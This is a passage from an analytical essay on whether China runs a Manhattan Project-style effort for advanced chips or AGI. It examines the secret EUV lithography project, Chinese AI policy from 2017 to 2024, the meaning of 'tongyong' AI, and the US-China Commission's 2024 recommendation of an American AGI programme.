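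The leadership responded with more central direction, roughly the reverse of what Wu wanted. Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that senior officials were angry that tens of billions of dollars had not produced breakthroughs like those of earlier national programmes. They had reason to be angry, since Duchâtel and colleagues find that of the ten sectors in "Made in China 2025", the government's 2015 industrial plan, only semiconductors missed their targets. But foreign governments had also restricted the tools that chipmakers needed, so the missed targets don't show whether a more market-led policy would have done better.

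### How the press reported Xi's call in September 2022

The same Bloomberg story helped introduce English readers to the whole-nation system as a chip policy. It covered the meeting at which Xi's reform commission adopted the guideline on key core technologies. In the version TIME published, Xi invoked the "so-called 'whole nation system' that propelled China's space and nuclear weapons programs" while American sanctions threatened China's efforts to become self-reliant in semiconductors.

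Xinhua's summary of the meeting did not name chips, but the reporters almost certainly understood the meeting's purpose correctly, because Global Times reached the same conclusion within hours. It told its readers that the core technologies were mostly chips, software and industrial materials.

Other parts of the story are more misleading. The reporters wrote that officials had largely set the approach aside after the bomb and the Olympics and that Xi was "reactivating" it, although the new whole-nation system had been in the national science plan since 2011. They left out the summary's line about giving full play to the market. They mentioned about a trillion dollars of government funding for "the technology initiative", only part of which was for chip projects. A hasty reader could easily mistake the whole sum for the chip budget, which would then seem several times larger than any estimate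 the Commission later used.

The story briefly mentioned AI as one of several fields in which Washington was trying to hold China back, and did not mention AGI. In October 2022, a month after the meeting, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### The secret effort to build an EUV machine

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) is the most detailed public account of China's work on lithography. It relies mainly on anonymous sources familiar with the project. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to the reporters.

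According to these people, engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The team includes former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, who reverse-engineered the company's technology. They salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, and used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for anyone who succeeds.

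The prototype could generate EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics. An EUV machine makes this light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to produce. ASML buys its optics from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese researchers had struggled to get comparable ones.

The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. The same 18-year gap, starting in 2025, would end in 2043. China should be quicker because, as former ASML engineer Jeff Koch told Reuters, it isn't starting from zero. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*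 (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as its baseline and puts commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s.

Reuters reported that the Chinese government ran the EUV project under a semiconductor strategy that state media had linked to Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefed senior leaders on progress. This arrangement is some of the best evidence that the Party has used its new central institutions to push a particular technology, although Reuters did not report any specific order from Ding or his commission.

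The comparison with the Manhattan Project came from the anonymous insiders, and Reuters put it in the headline. One of them said China wanted to make advanced chips entirely on Chinese machines and get the United States out of its supply chains. Nobody in the article described the goal as AGI.

### Lithography in late 2026

China made more visible progress with the older DUV technology in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that production of immersion machines had begun under a company called Shanghai Aishengna. The company had delivered its first five, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), reportedly with guidance from experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026)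 compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

Huawei's role here resembles its role in EUV. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei was investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories, including those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called this project management and said the work needed "a central orchestrating power". Huawei was using its money and influence to solve the coordination problem that Fu Liang had described in 2022. But the main machine still had Zeiss lenses, even though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China's lithography industry was therefore less independent than the delivery of five domestic machines suggests.

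The EUV prototype had not made any chips by August 2026, according to James. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that its output is 15 watts, whereas ASML's production machines need hundreds, and that mass production is three to five years away. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine.

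Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean specialists doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that the publicity was meant partly to persuade Washington and its allies that export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-backed projects have to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Both explanations fit a start-up's public launch better than the Shenzhen project, which hid its workers' names.

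Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in September 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). He presented "LogicFolding", a chip design method that shortens the paths signals travel, as a way to improve performance while China lacked the best tools. Huawei says this approach will give its high-end chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. This is the company's own forecast, but it shows that Chinese engineers are not relying on EUV alone.

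### How close is this to a Manhattan Project?

The answer depends on whether the comparison is with the EUV project or with chip policy as a whole.

| Feature of the Manhattan Project | EUV project | Chip policy as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | Yes: a Chinese machine that can make advanced chips | No: goals range from legacy chips to AI processors |
| One command | Partly: the government runs it and Huawei coordinates | No: ministries, provinces, funds and companies all make decisions |
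| Crash timetable | Partly: urgent, but about a decade from start to test chips | No: a series of long-term targets |
| Secrecy | Yes | Partly: public goals, with some secret projects |
| Concentration of money and people | Probably: thousands of engineers, total budget unknown | Large sums, spread across many places and products |

The most striking similarity to the Manhattan Project is the secrecy. Recruits worked under false names with false identity cards, and former ASML colleagues who recognised each other had to use the aliases. Reuters was told that Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were working on, much like the workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Some semiconductor staff slept on site and could not go home during the working week.

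Command is harder to judge. In Manhattan Project terms, Huawei does part of General Groves's job and part of DuPont's. It can influence suppliers by investing in them and buying their products, but there is no public evidence that it can compel SMIC to use a machine. Ding's commission may have that power, but no outsider has documented a case of the commission using it.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on timing. Reuters traces the prototype to a six-year government push for self-sufficiency, so the project will have taken nine to eleven years if the machine makes its first working chips between 2028 and 2030. Groves took less than three years, partly because he built plants for unproven processes. China has reportedly built a prototype and started improving it, as a cautious engineering company would.

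Still, the insiders had good reasons for their comparison. The EUV project has a narrow goal and strong state backing, and its staff work under wartime levels of secrecy. Groenewegen-Lau found no public shortlist of top priorities, but a project like this could have been at the top of a secret one. The label is much harder to apply to the rest of the chip industry. Duchâtel and colleagues list targets for 2030 that include 600 billion chips a year, half the world's capacity for mature chips, and breakthroughs in 3 to 5 nanometre processes. Those are the goals of a country that wants to dominate an industry, and most have little to do with the most advanced chips.

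### From chips to AGI

Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) summarised the Reuters investigation but left the word "chips" out of its headline. Reuters' own headline, which the newspaper Daily Sabah changed in its reprint, described a Manhattan Project to rival the West in AI chips, and the article's opening sentence listed smartphones and weapons alongside AI. Semafor's change is small and understandable, since EUV machines are used to make the best AI chips, but it turns evidence about manufacturing into a claim about AI.

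China's effort to produce advanced chips does not show that it is making an extraordinary effort to reach AGI. It is reasonable to think that the chip effort is extraordinary and that AGI would need huge numbers of advanced chips, but a Chinese government with no interest in AGI would have nearly as much reason to make the same effort. It would still want phones and data centres that the US government couldn't cut off, better weapons, and a share of one of the world's most valuable industries.

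The dates are also evidence against calling the chip programme an AGI programme. The government launched the Big Fund in 2014 and began aggressively recruiting foreign-based chip experts in 2019, years before ChatGPT made AGI a mainstream policy subject. AGI could have become a reason for the programme later, but it could have been an original reason only if officials were thinking about it unusually early.

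How Chinese companies use their best chips is better evidence. In late 2025, Huawei released the Kirin 9030 Pro, which according to Lee was the most advanced chip yet made in China, and put it in a phone. A government that ranked AGI above everything else would presumably have told SMIC to save its best production lines for AI processors. The example is limited because Huawei also makes AI chips, and its phones help pay for them. But it suggests that in 2025 nobody was making the country's leading chip designer put AGI first.

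Chips still matter for AGI. Low and colleagues call the restrictions on lithography machines a crucial bottleneck for China's AI chip efforts, so a government that did want AGI would have to solve this problem or find a way around it. Success would give China an option it now lacks, whatever its leaders originally intended. Slow progress wouldn't rule out a small state project. The Commission notes that national security uses of AI probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, and a determined government could try to gather its scarce chips in one place. To show that Beijing was doing so for AGI, an analyst would need evidence about who gets the chips and what officials have asked the recipients to build.

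## AI policy and the first claims of a Chinese AGI programme, 2017 to 2024

By November 2024, when the Commission reported, the Chinese government had been promoting AI as a national priority for more than seven years. It had a plan with a 2030 deadline, an AI megaproject and a scheme to link up the country's computing centres, and it supported an institute in Beijing whose only stated mission was AGI. Different agencies ran these efforts for different reasons, and only the institute was plainly about AGI, although they can sound like parts of one programme when listed together.

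### Was AGI in the 2017 plan?

In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Analysts disagree about whether it also aims at AGI. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China, and three co-authors wrote in a 2023 CSET report that the plan announced China's intention to create AGI. Heide found in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) contains support for both views. It quotes a line from the plan about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", but then says that early policy stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong* AI),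 although those characters appear in the quoted line.

The term appears in the plan only as a subject for research. The 2030 target is leadership in AI generally, which China could achieve without AGI, for example by building excellent factory robots.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, put more weight on another of the plan's phrases, "first-mover advantage" (先发优势). They take it to imply that the first mover's lead will keep growing, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. That argument is common in discussions of AGI, but here it is their inference from the phrase. In 2022 Chinese officials applied the idea of first-mover advantage to key core technologies in general, most of which can't improve themselves.

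Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018 and urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. Johnson thinks the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". It may have, but a leader seeking narrower advances, such as better computer vision, could have given the same speech. A week later, DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) introduced its translation by relating the session to China's goals for development and governance.

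In practice, the government's priorities in these years were mostly narrower. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists them as facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. From 2017 officials also named leading companies to a "national team" (国家队) for AI, and each company was to develop a particular area and set its standards.

### A $300 million megaproject

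Also in 2017, the government added AI to its list of megaprojects. The name "megaproject" sounds more like a Manhattan Project than the name of anything else the government did before 2024, so the AI megaproject's size matters.

The figure in circulation for Beijing's spending on the megaproject, about $300 million, comes from an article that ChinaTalk published in early 2025, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic says that Beijing spent only that much, and that the money ended up funding dozens of small research projects instead of a giant computing cluster. The anonymous writer doesn't name a budget document, give the years covered or say whether the total includes money from companies and local governments, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

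Even so, the figure would have to be about a hundred times too low for the AI megaproject to match the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. The third phase of the Big Fund, which invests in chips, raised roughly 160 times the megaproject's figure. The description of many small grants is also believable, since other megaprojects worked that way.

### The computing network

In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, launched a much more ambitious infrastructure project to connect computing centres across the country and move more data processing to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a policy brief from MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes one part of the project, the "China Computing Net", which Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen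 leads together with Huawei. The network distributes computing power, which Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, compared to electricity because customers pay for what they use and needn't care where it comes from. It can combine different kinds of chip, which is useful because China has trouble buying the best ones.

Peng Cheng is also an early, direct link between large AI models and the new whole-nation system. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded the laboratory in 2018. It has trained its own large language model, and its computers helped Huawei develop the PanGu models. The laboratory says on its website that it is implementing the new whole-nation system for tackling key core technologies, and gives the official formula nearly in full. Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's science and technology commission, has visited the laboratory. An American analyst who connected the phrase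 with AI in 2024 therefore had grounds for doing so.

But a computing utility is close to the opposite of a crash programme. It shares a scarce resource among many users, whereas training one very large model works best with thousands of processors constantly exchanging data, usually in one place. According to MERICS, more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, and Chinese companies and laboratories had produced 79 large models by that May. Liu Liehong, the head of the new National Data Administration, warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" building.

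China's AI chips were scattered too. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China would add more than a million of them in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but says they went to small centres that were often underused. The Believer replies that China would build such clusters if American export controls didn't stop it from getting the chips. Export controls would explain a shortage, but not why the chips were scattered. A government that was short of chips and wanted AGI above all else would have had even more reason to pool them. Perhaps the leadership wanted to but couldn't make cities and companies give them up, in which case it lacked the kind of authority that General Groves had.

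### What the Politburo meant by *tongyong* AI

On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo held a regular meeting on the economy. According to the official summary, the members agreed that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, create an ecosystem for innovation and take care to prevent risks. The sentence came just after a passage on electric vehicles, charging points and upgrades to the power grid. Irene, a writer for ChinaTalk, thought this was the first time the term had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi (*Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*).

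In the term 通用人工智能, 人工智能 means artificial intelligence. 通用 (*tongyong*) is harder to translate because it is an everyday word for things that have general or common use. Heide notes that translators render the whole term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The first usually means a machine as capable as a person, while the last could describe a chatbot that writes both emails and computer code.

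Most English-language journalists chose the first. Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post reported that the Politburo wanted China to pay attention to AGI, which they described as a more powerful version of current AI.

There were decent reasons for this choice. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that people in the field were discussing little besides AGI that spring. Irene found older official uses in which the stronger meaning fits well. In 2019 the newspaper of China's state prosecutors ran an opinion article on how to assign criminal responsibility for the acts of AGI robots, a question that would not arise if the term meant only better software tools.

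Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang think the ambiguity is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that "both sides are talking the same endgame". They said the computer scientist Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team had also studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

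This is good evidence of what Chinese AI researchers mean, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo's 24 members meant at a meeting about the economy. Hannas and Chang had been more cautious in a 2022 study with two co-authors. They avoided "AGI" because it tied the goal too closely to human intelligence, and preferred "general AI". In the Chinese documents they had read, the term covered systems less capable than people as well as systems that matched or surpassed them. On that definition, the Politburo could have been endorsing almost any AI broader than a single-purpose system such as face recognition.

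ChinaTalk describes an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that referred directly to the meeting a couple of months later. The article contrasted *tongyong* AI, which could handle many tasks, with specialised AI, which could handle only one, and said that *tongyong* AI was still at an early stage. Nurmamat's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* covered what may have been the same article, which listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as uses. The South China Morning Post again translated the term as "artificial general intelligence", which gave its readers the impression that the Party hoped to use AGI for tasks such as office work.

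Clarifications like this matter in China because lower officials use them to work out what a short sentence from the leadership requires of them. But the state press didn't consistently use the modest meaning. Economic Daily, another official newspaper, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined *tongyong* AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" (Heide's translation). This definition is more demanding than the modest one, since uses such as weather forecasting don't require autonomy or creativity.

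The same two characters also appear in projects with no obvious connection to AGI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023) invited proposals on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods, using 可通用 for "generalisable". It called for mathematicians to explain why deep learning works, methods that needed less hand-labelled data, and applications in science. An analyst who counted every search result for 通用 as AGI research would include this programme. It reads more like a normal university grant scheme, though it also aims to support China's leading position in international technological competition.

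The April 2023 sentence most likely meant that China's leaders had noticed ChatGPT and wanted Chinese companies to have something as good. Some of them may have been thinking about human-level machines. The sentence gave no target, date, budget or responsible agency, so what officials did next is a better guide to how seriously they took it.

### What officials did next

Beijing's city government moved first, issuing two policies on *tongyong* AI within weeks. Heide's summary of them mostly covers shortages. The city called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool computing power and subsidise it for teams training large models. It intended to get more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A similar partnership, with nine founding members, would supply training data. The city also wanted research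 on reasoning, on AI that acts by itself and on "intent alignment", which means getting models to do what people want.

Johnson calls the measures of May 2023, the first of these policies, the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable goal. The measures include "exploring new paths" to *tongyong* AI through robotics and brain-inspired systems, and also list medicine, finance, self-driving cars and city administration as places to use it. The policies gave real support to companies and laboratories that wanted to build AGI, but the city did not have unlimited funding for this work and had to borrow processors from the neighbouring province.

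Other places did much the same with less emphasis on research. They again followed the Olympic model, with many entrants and not much selection. 杨, 杨 and colleagues (2023), reporters for Economic Daily, described Shenzhen's plan for a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). They also reported experts' advice against everyone rushing in at once and building the same things. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition that attracted more than 300 teams. A contest in Inner Mongolia, home to many of the country's data centres, drew over 120 companies. Wuhan had started earlier, in May 2021, when Huawei, a state research institute and a local development zone announced a general AI platform there, according to CSET. The platform was meant as a basis for "autonomously controllable AGI", but its immediate aim was to get AI into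 the city's industry, science and commerce.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included *tongyong* AI in a new funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. ChinaTalk reports that the *tongyong* AI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The figure covers only what one ministry asked for in one scheme. Chinese technology companies could and did buy more chips than that with their own money, and a secret project would be unlikely to advertise for applicants. The request is still good evidence of how an important ministry understood the Politburo's sentence. Its officials apparently saw *tongyong* AI as one of several promising new industries, and asked for a facility about a hundredth the size of the largest American ones.

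Some prominent people did ask for more, and they invoked the new whole-nation system. Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a technology conference in May 2023 that China should use the system to make breakthroughs in key core AI technologies, according to Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023). Two months later People's Daily printed a shortened article from Economic Daily that opened with the Politburo's sentence on *tongyong* AI and then urged the country to use the system's strengths to become self-reliant in AI. *Tongyong* AI and the new whole-nation system thus appeared together in the Party's own newspaper almost two years before Xi applied the system to AI. The rest of the article was about attracting private investment, training staff and getting AI into ordinary businesses.

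Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the government's purpose in similar terms in March 2024. According to the China Development Forum's summary of his speech, he said the government had always treated merging AI with the economy as an important goal, and he did not present AGI as the aim.

### The CSET case for an AGI programme

Hannas, Chang and their colleagues at CSET think this kind of evidence leaves out most of what matters. After years of reading Chinese scientific papers and institute publications, they argue that China has been working towards general AI in earnest since at least 2017, with state support and by several routes at once. Their 2022 study profiles about 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. One of these, a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu,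 said in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI. Another, Alibaba's research arm, set itself the goal in 2021 of having the world's leading general AI model.

A company or institute may say it is pursuing AGI in order to attract money, so Hannas and his co-authors tried to check the claims against published research. For the 2023 report they chose a dozen topics they regarded as stepping stones to AGI, including memory, reasoning, reinforcement learning and machine awareness. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers by scientists in China, had a specialist judge the results, and then looked up other work by the most interesting authors. They ended up with 850 papers by more than 2,000 people, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

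Hannas and his co-authors found Chinese scientists working on every topic, and identified another 61 papers about AGI in general. Of 20 organisations that had publicly declared interest in AGI, 17 had papers in the collection, with an average of 25 each, compared with about four for all the Chinese institutions. The researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

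They also found the work heavily concentrated in Beijing, where they credit five institutions with 70 per cent of the papers. That share is probably too high, because it adds together the five institutions' separate totals. The institutions work closely together, and a paper with authors from two of them would be counted twice. Beijing would still be the main centre on any reasonable count.

The authors acknowledge the study's limits. They left out thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and urban surveillance, so the 850 papers they chose can't show what share of Chinese AI research leads towards AGI. They relied on expert opinion to choose the papers, and nobody outside the team can reproduce that selection. They also point out that governments don't usually publish strategic research.

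The stepping stones are also broad enough to include a lot of ordinary machine learning, such as computer vision and learning from a few examples. The researchers did not run the same search on another country, but it would surely have found a large collection of American or British papers too. They also counted national government funding in a paper's favour when choosing whose other work to look up, so the collection is risky evidence of how much the state was paying for.

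The papers show that many capable Chinese scientists were working on problems that matter for AGI, and that some of them wanted to reach it. A national crash programme would also need someone to set them a common goal and a deadline, and to move people and money when a team fell behind. The 850 papers came from 370 Chinese institutions, and 66 of the papers listed an American affiliation, whereas Manhattan Project scientists did not publish with colleagues in Germany, the rival power.

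### BIGAI and the routes around language models

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is stronger evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. The city government and two national ministries backed its founding in 2020, and it works with Peking and Tsinghua Universities. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls it the only Chinese laboratory to openly embrace AGI as its sole mission. It has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 leading scientists educated in the United States and Britain. Its founding director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision specialist who returned to China after running a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years.

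The state kept supporting BIGAI. According to the institute's brochure, Zhu started special undergraduate classes in general AI at both universities in 2021, and BIGAI and Peking University jointly founded a national key laboratory in the field in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented "Tongtong", a simulated little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent. The city government mentioned Tongtong in its annual work report.

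Zhu thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the wrong method and too expensive. BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big task", meaning that a machine should use a common-sense grasp of the physical world to manage a wide range of tasks after seeing few examples, as a child does. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises a January 2025 interview in which he still argued that China should explore several routes at once and not follow the American one.

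Others in China held similar views. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human thought, and *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets out other Chinese scientists' doubts about relying on language models. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* summarises a June 2023 speech by Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister. As its title suggests, he saw AI's future partly in combining brains with machines.

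The best argument against looking for AGI projects by counting processors is that some of China's AGI researchers may think giant clusters are a mistake. If they do, we can infer little about their ambition from a data centre of 1,024 processors. Foreign analysts who watch only the companies training language models could miss a breakthrough made elsewhere, and Hannas and Chang are right that it would be foolish to be surprised in this way.

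It is a better argument for watching BIGAI than for believing in a national programme. The Manhattan Project also followed several routes at once, but under a single command, and there is no public sign that China's AGI researchers had one. BIGAI avoided large language models while the city government that backed it was looking for processors to train such models, and Peng Cheng Laboratory was training its own. An institute with room for 1,000 people is large by academic standards but tiny compared with the Manhattan Project.

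Private companies also had AGI ambitions, and theirs mostly involved language models. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the start-up DeepSeek, as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI as calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. DeepSeek's parent company funded its work. Alibaba had put $1 billion into Moonshot, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, thought that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI. By the end of 2024, China had scientists and entrepreneurs who wanted AGI, and a government that helped some of them.

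### Zhu Songchun's proposal

In March 2023 Zhu himself suggested that China raise the development of AGI to the level of a present-day "Two Bombs, One Satellite", according to a report translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*. He said that AGI's influence would be equivalent to that of an atomic bomb in information technology, and that the first country to build a truly general intelligence would have an "ace in the hole". He wanted national planning, with research, industry and investment funds under domestic control. He made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each spring alongside the legislature and whose members submit proposals on all sorts of subjects.

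CSET describes this slightly differently, writing in its summary that Zhu told high-level state bodies his AGI project was as important as the bomb and satellite programmes. This is a fair account of Zhu's opinion, but it could be misread to mean that the project already had that status, when the translated report makes clear that he was asking for it.

Zhu's petition shows that he thought China was not treating AGI as it had treated the bomb, and as head of the state's own AGI institute he was better placed than almost anyone to know. He warned that the gap with the United States might continue to widen. To show how far behind China was, he cited Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI and more than $2 billion that he said the United States had put into university laboratories working on AGI.

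The inference could be wrong. Zhu could have been asking for a higher rank for work that already had one, and a secret programme might have left him out, though it would have been odd to hide an AGI project from the man the state had brought home to lead AGI research. He also stood to benefit, because BIGAI would have been an obvious recipient of the money. That is a reason to discount his claims about the importance of AGI, but less of a reason to doubt his complaint that the country lacked a plan.

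Other delegates made similar complaints that spring. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, wanted big technology companies and key research institutions to team up as Microsoft and OpenAI had. Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek asked for a public computing platform for large models. Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, said that Chinese institutions developing large models mostly imitated and competed with one another, and he proposed emergency megaprojects to speed up progress. These requests suggest that the state had not already gathered the best people and machines in one place.

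The Politburo published its sentence on *tongyong* AI eight weeks after Zhu's proposal. He and the other delegates may have helped put the subject on the agenda, although ChatGPT alone could have done so. The public measures that followed were the Beijing partnerships, the provincial competitions and the ministry's 1,024 processors, and these were far from what Zhu had asked for.

At the next year's meetings, in March 2024, Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology complained that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread China's computing resources too thinly and delayed a model of national standing. MERICS quotes him as proposing that the state coordinate resources and form teams like those behind "Two Bombs, One Satellite". His remarks suggest that he knew of no decision by the leadership to accept Zhu's proposal.

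## How the US-China Commission came to recommend a Manhattan Project in 2024

In 2023 and 2024, the Chinese AI scientists Zhu Songchun and Zhang Yunquan asked for a national effort like the one that built China's atomic bomb. As far as outsiders can tell, neither got it. In November 2024, the US-China Commission recommended a similar effort to the US Congress, and one of its members explained the recommendation by saying that China was racing towards AGI.

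Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000, the same month that the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations. The Commission studies how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each house of Congress each choose three of its 12 members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and publish an annual report. Congress is free to ignore the Commission's advice. Tong's Reuters story about the 2024 report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, describes the Commission as bipartisan and known for hawkish proposals.

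### What the Commission asked for

The AGI recommendation is a single paragraph with two bullet points. The USCC wants Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The paragraph doesn't mention China or name any other competitor in the race.

The Commission's recommendation defines AGI in two ways in one sentence, as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that could do the work of an ordinary accountant, lawyer or programmer might meet the first standard but fail the second, and the second is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. A programme manager would need to know which one Congress was paying for. The wording may also not have been settled at publication, because The Washington Times (2024)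 quoted the sentence a week later with "usurp" where the Commission's document now has "surpass".

Under the first bullet point, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and the funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds the government a year at a time, but a data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. A multiyear contract makes the government a more dependable customer, and banks are more willing to lend against it.

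Under the second bullet point, the secretary of defense would give a "DX rating" to items in the AI "ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, through which the US government can require companies to fill certain orders ahead of others. The system has two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must fill a DO order before an ordinary commercial one, and a DX order before either. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programmes, such as nuclear missiles. With a DX rating, the builder of a data centre for the AGI programme could get transformers, turbines or chips before hospitals, car makers and most other military projects.

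The DX rating is the part of the recommendation that most resembles the original Manhattan Project. In September 1942, within days of taking charge, General Groves persuaded the War Production Board to let him use its highest priority rating, AAA, whenever he needed it. But Groves had one project with a definable list of needs, while an "ecosystem" could include anything from processors to power cables. A priority rating only works while few orders have it. If most of a factory's transformer orders were rated DX, the factory would again have to choose among them.

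The Commission left out most of the other things that made the Manhattan Project distinctive. It named no budget, leader or deadline, and did not discuss secrecy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who says he proposed the idea, told Axios that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch and that they would have to involve contracts with AI companies. He said Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry.

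That is true, and DuPont is a good example. But the US government also uses contracts with industry for routine purchases such as trucks, and they are one of the main tools of China's new whole-nation system. The programme Kuiken described has a single goal, as the Manhattan Project did, but its methods look more like those of the system the Party says it is building.

### From the February hearing to the vote

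The Commission began work on its 2024 report with a hearing on technology on 1 February, published as the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Nine witnesses appeared on three panels, which covered Chinese information technology in the United States, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications. Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel co-chaired the hearing.

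Helberg's opening statement contains much of the reasoning behind the later recommendation. He called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, from finding a flaw in software to predicting an enemy's next move. He also argued that keeping level with China would not be enough for the United States. China has about four times as many people, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy could be four times as large and its armed forces perhaps four times as strong. "Parity means the West is losing," he said, and he wanted American policy to aim for dominance.

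In February, one of the commissioners most interested in AI already wanted the United States to stay ahead, whatever it took, but he did not present AGI as the goal. He did not use the term or mention the Manhattan Project, and he spent much of his statement on TikTok and the Chinese internet.

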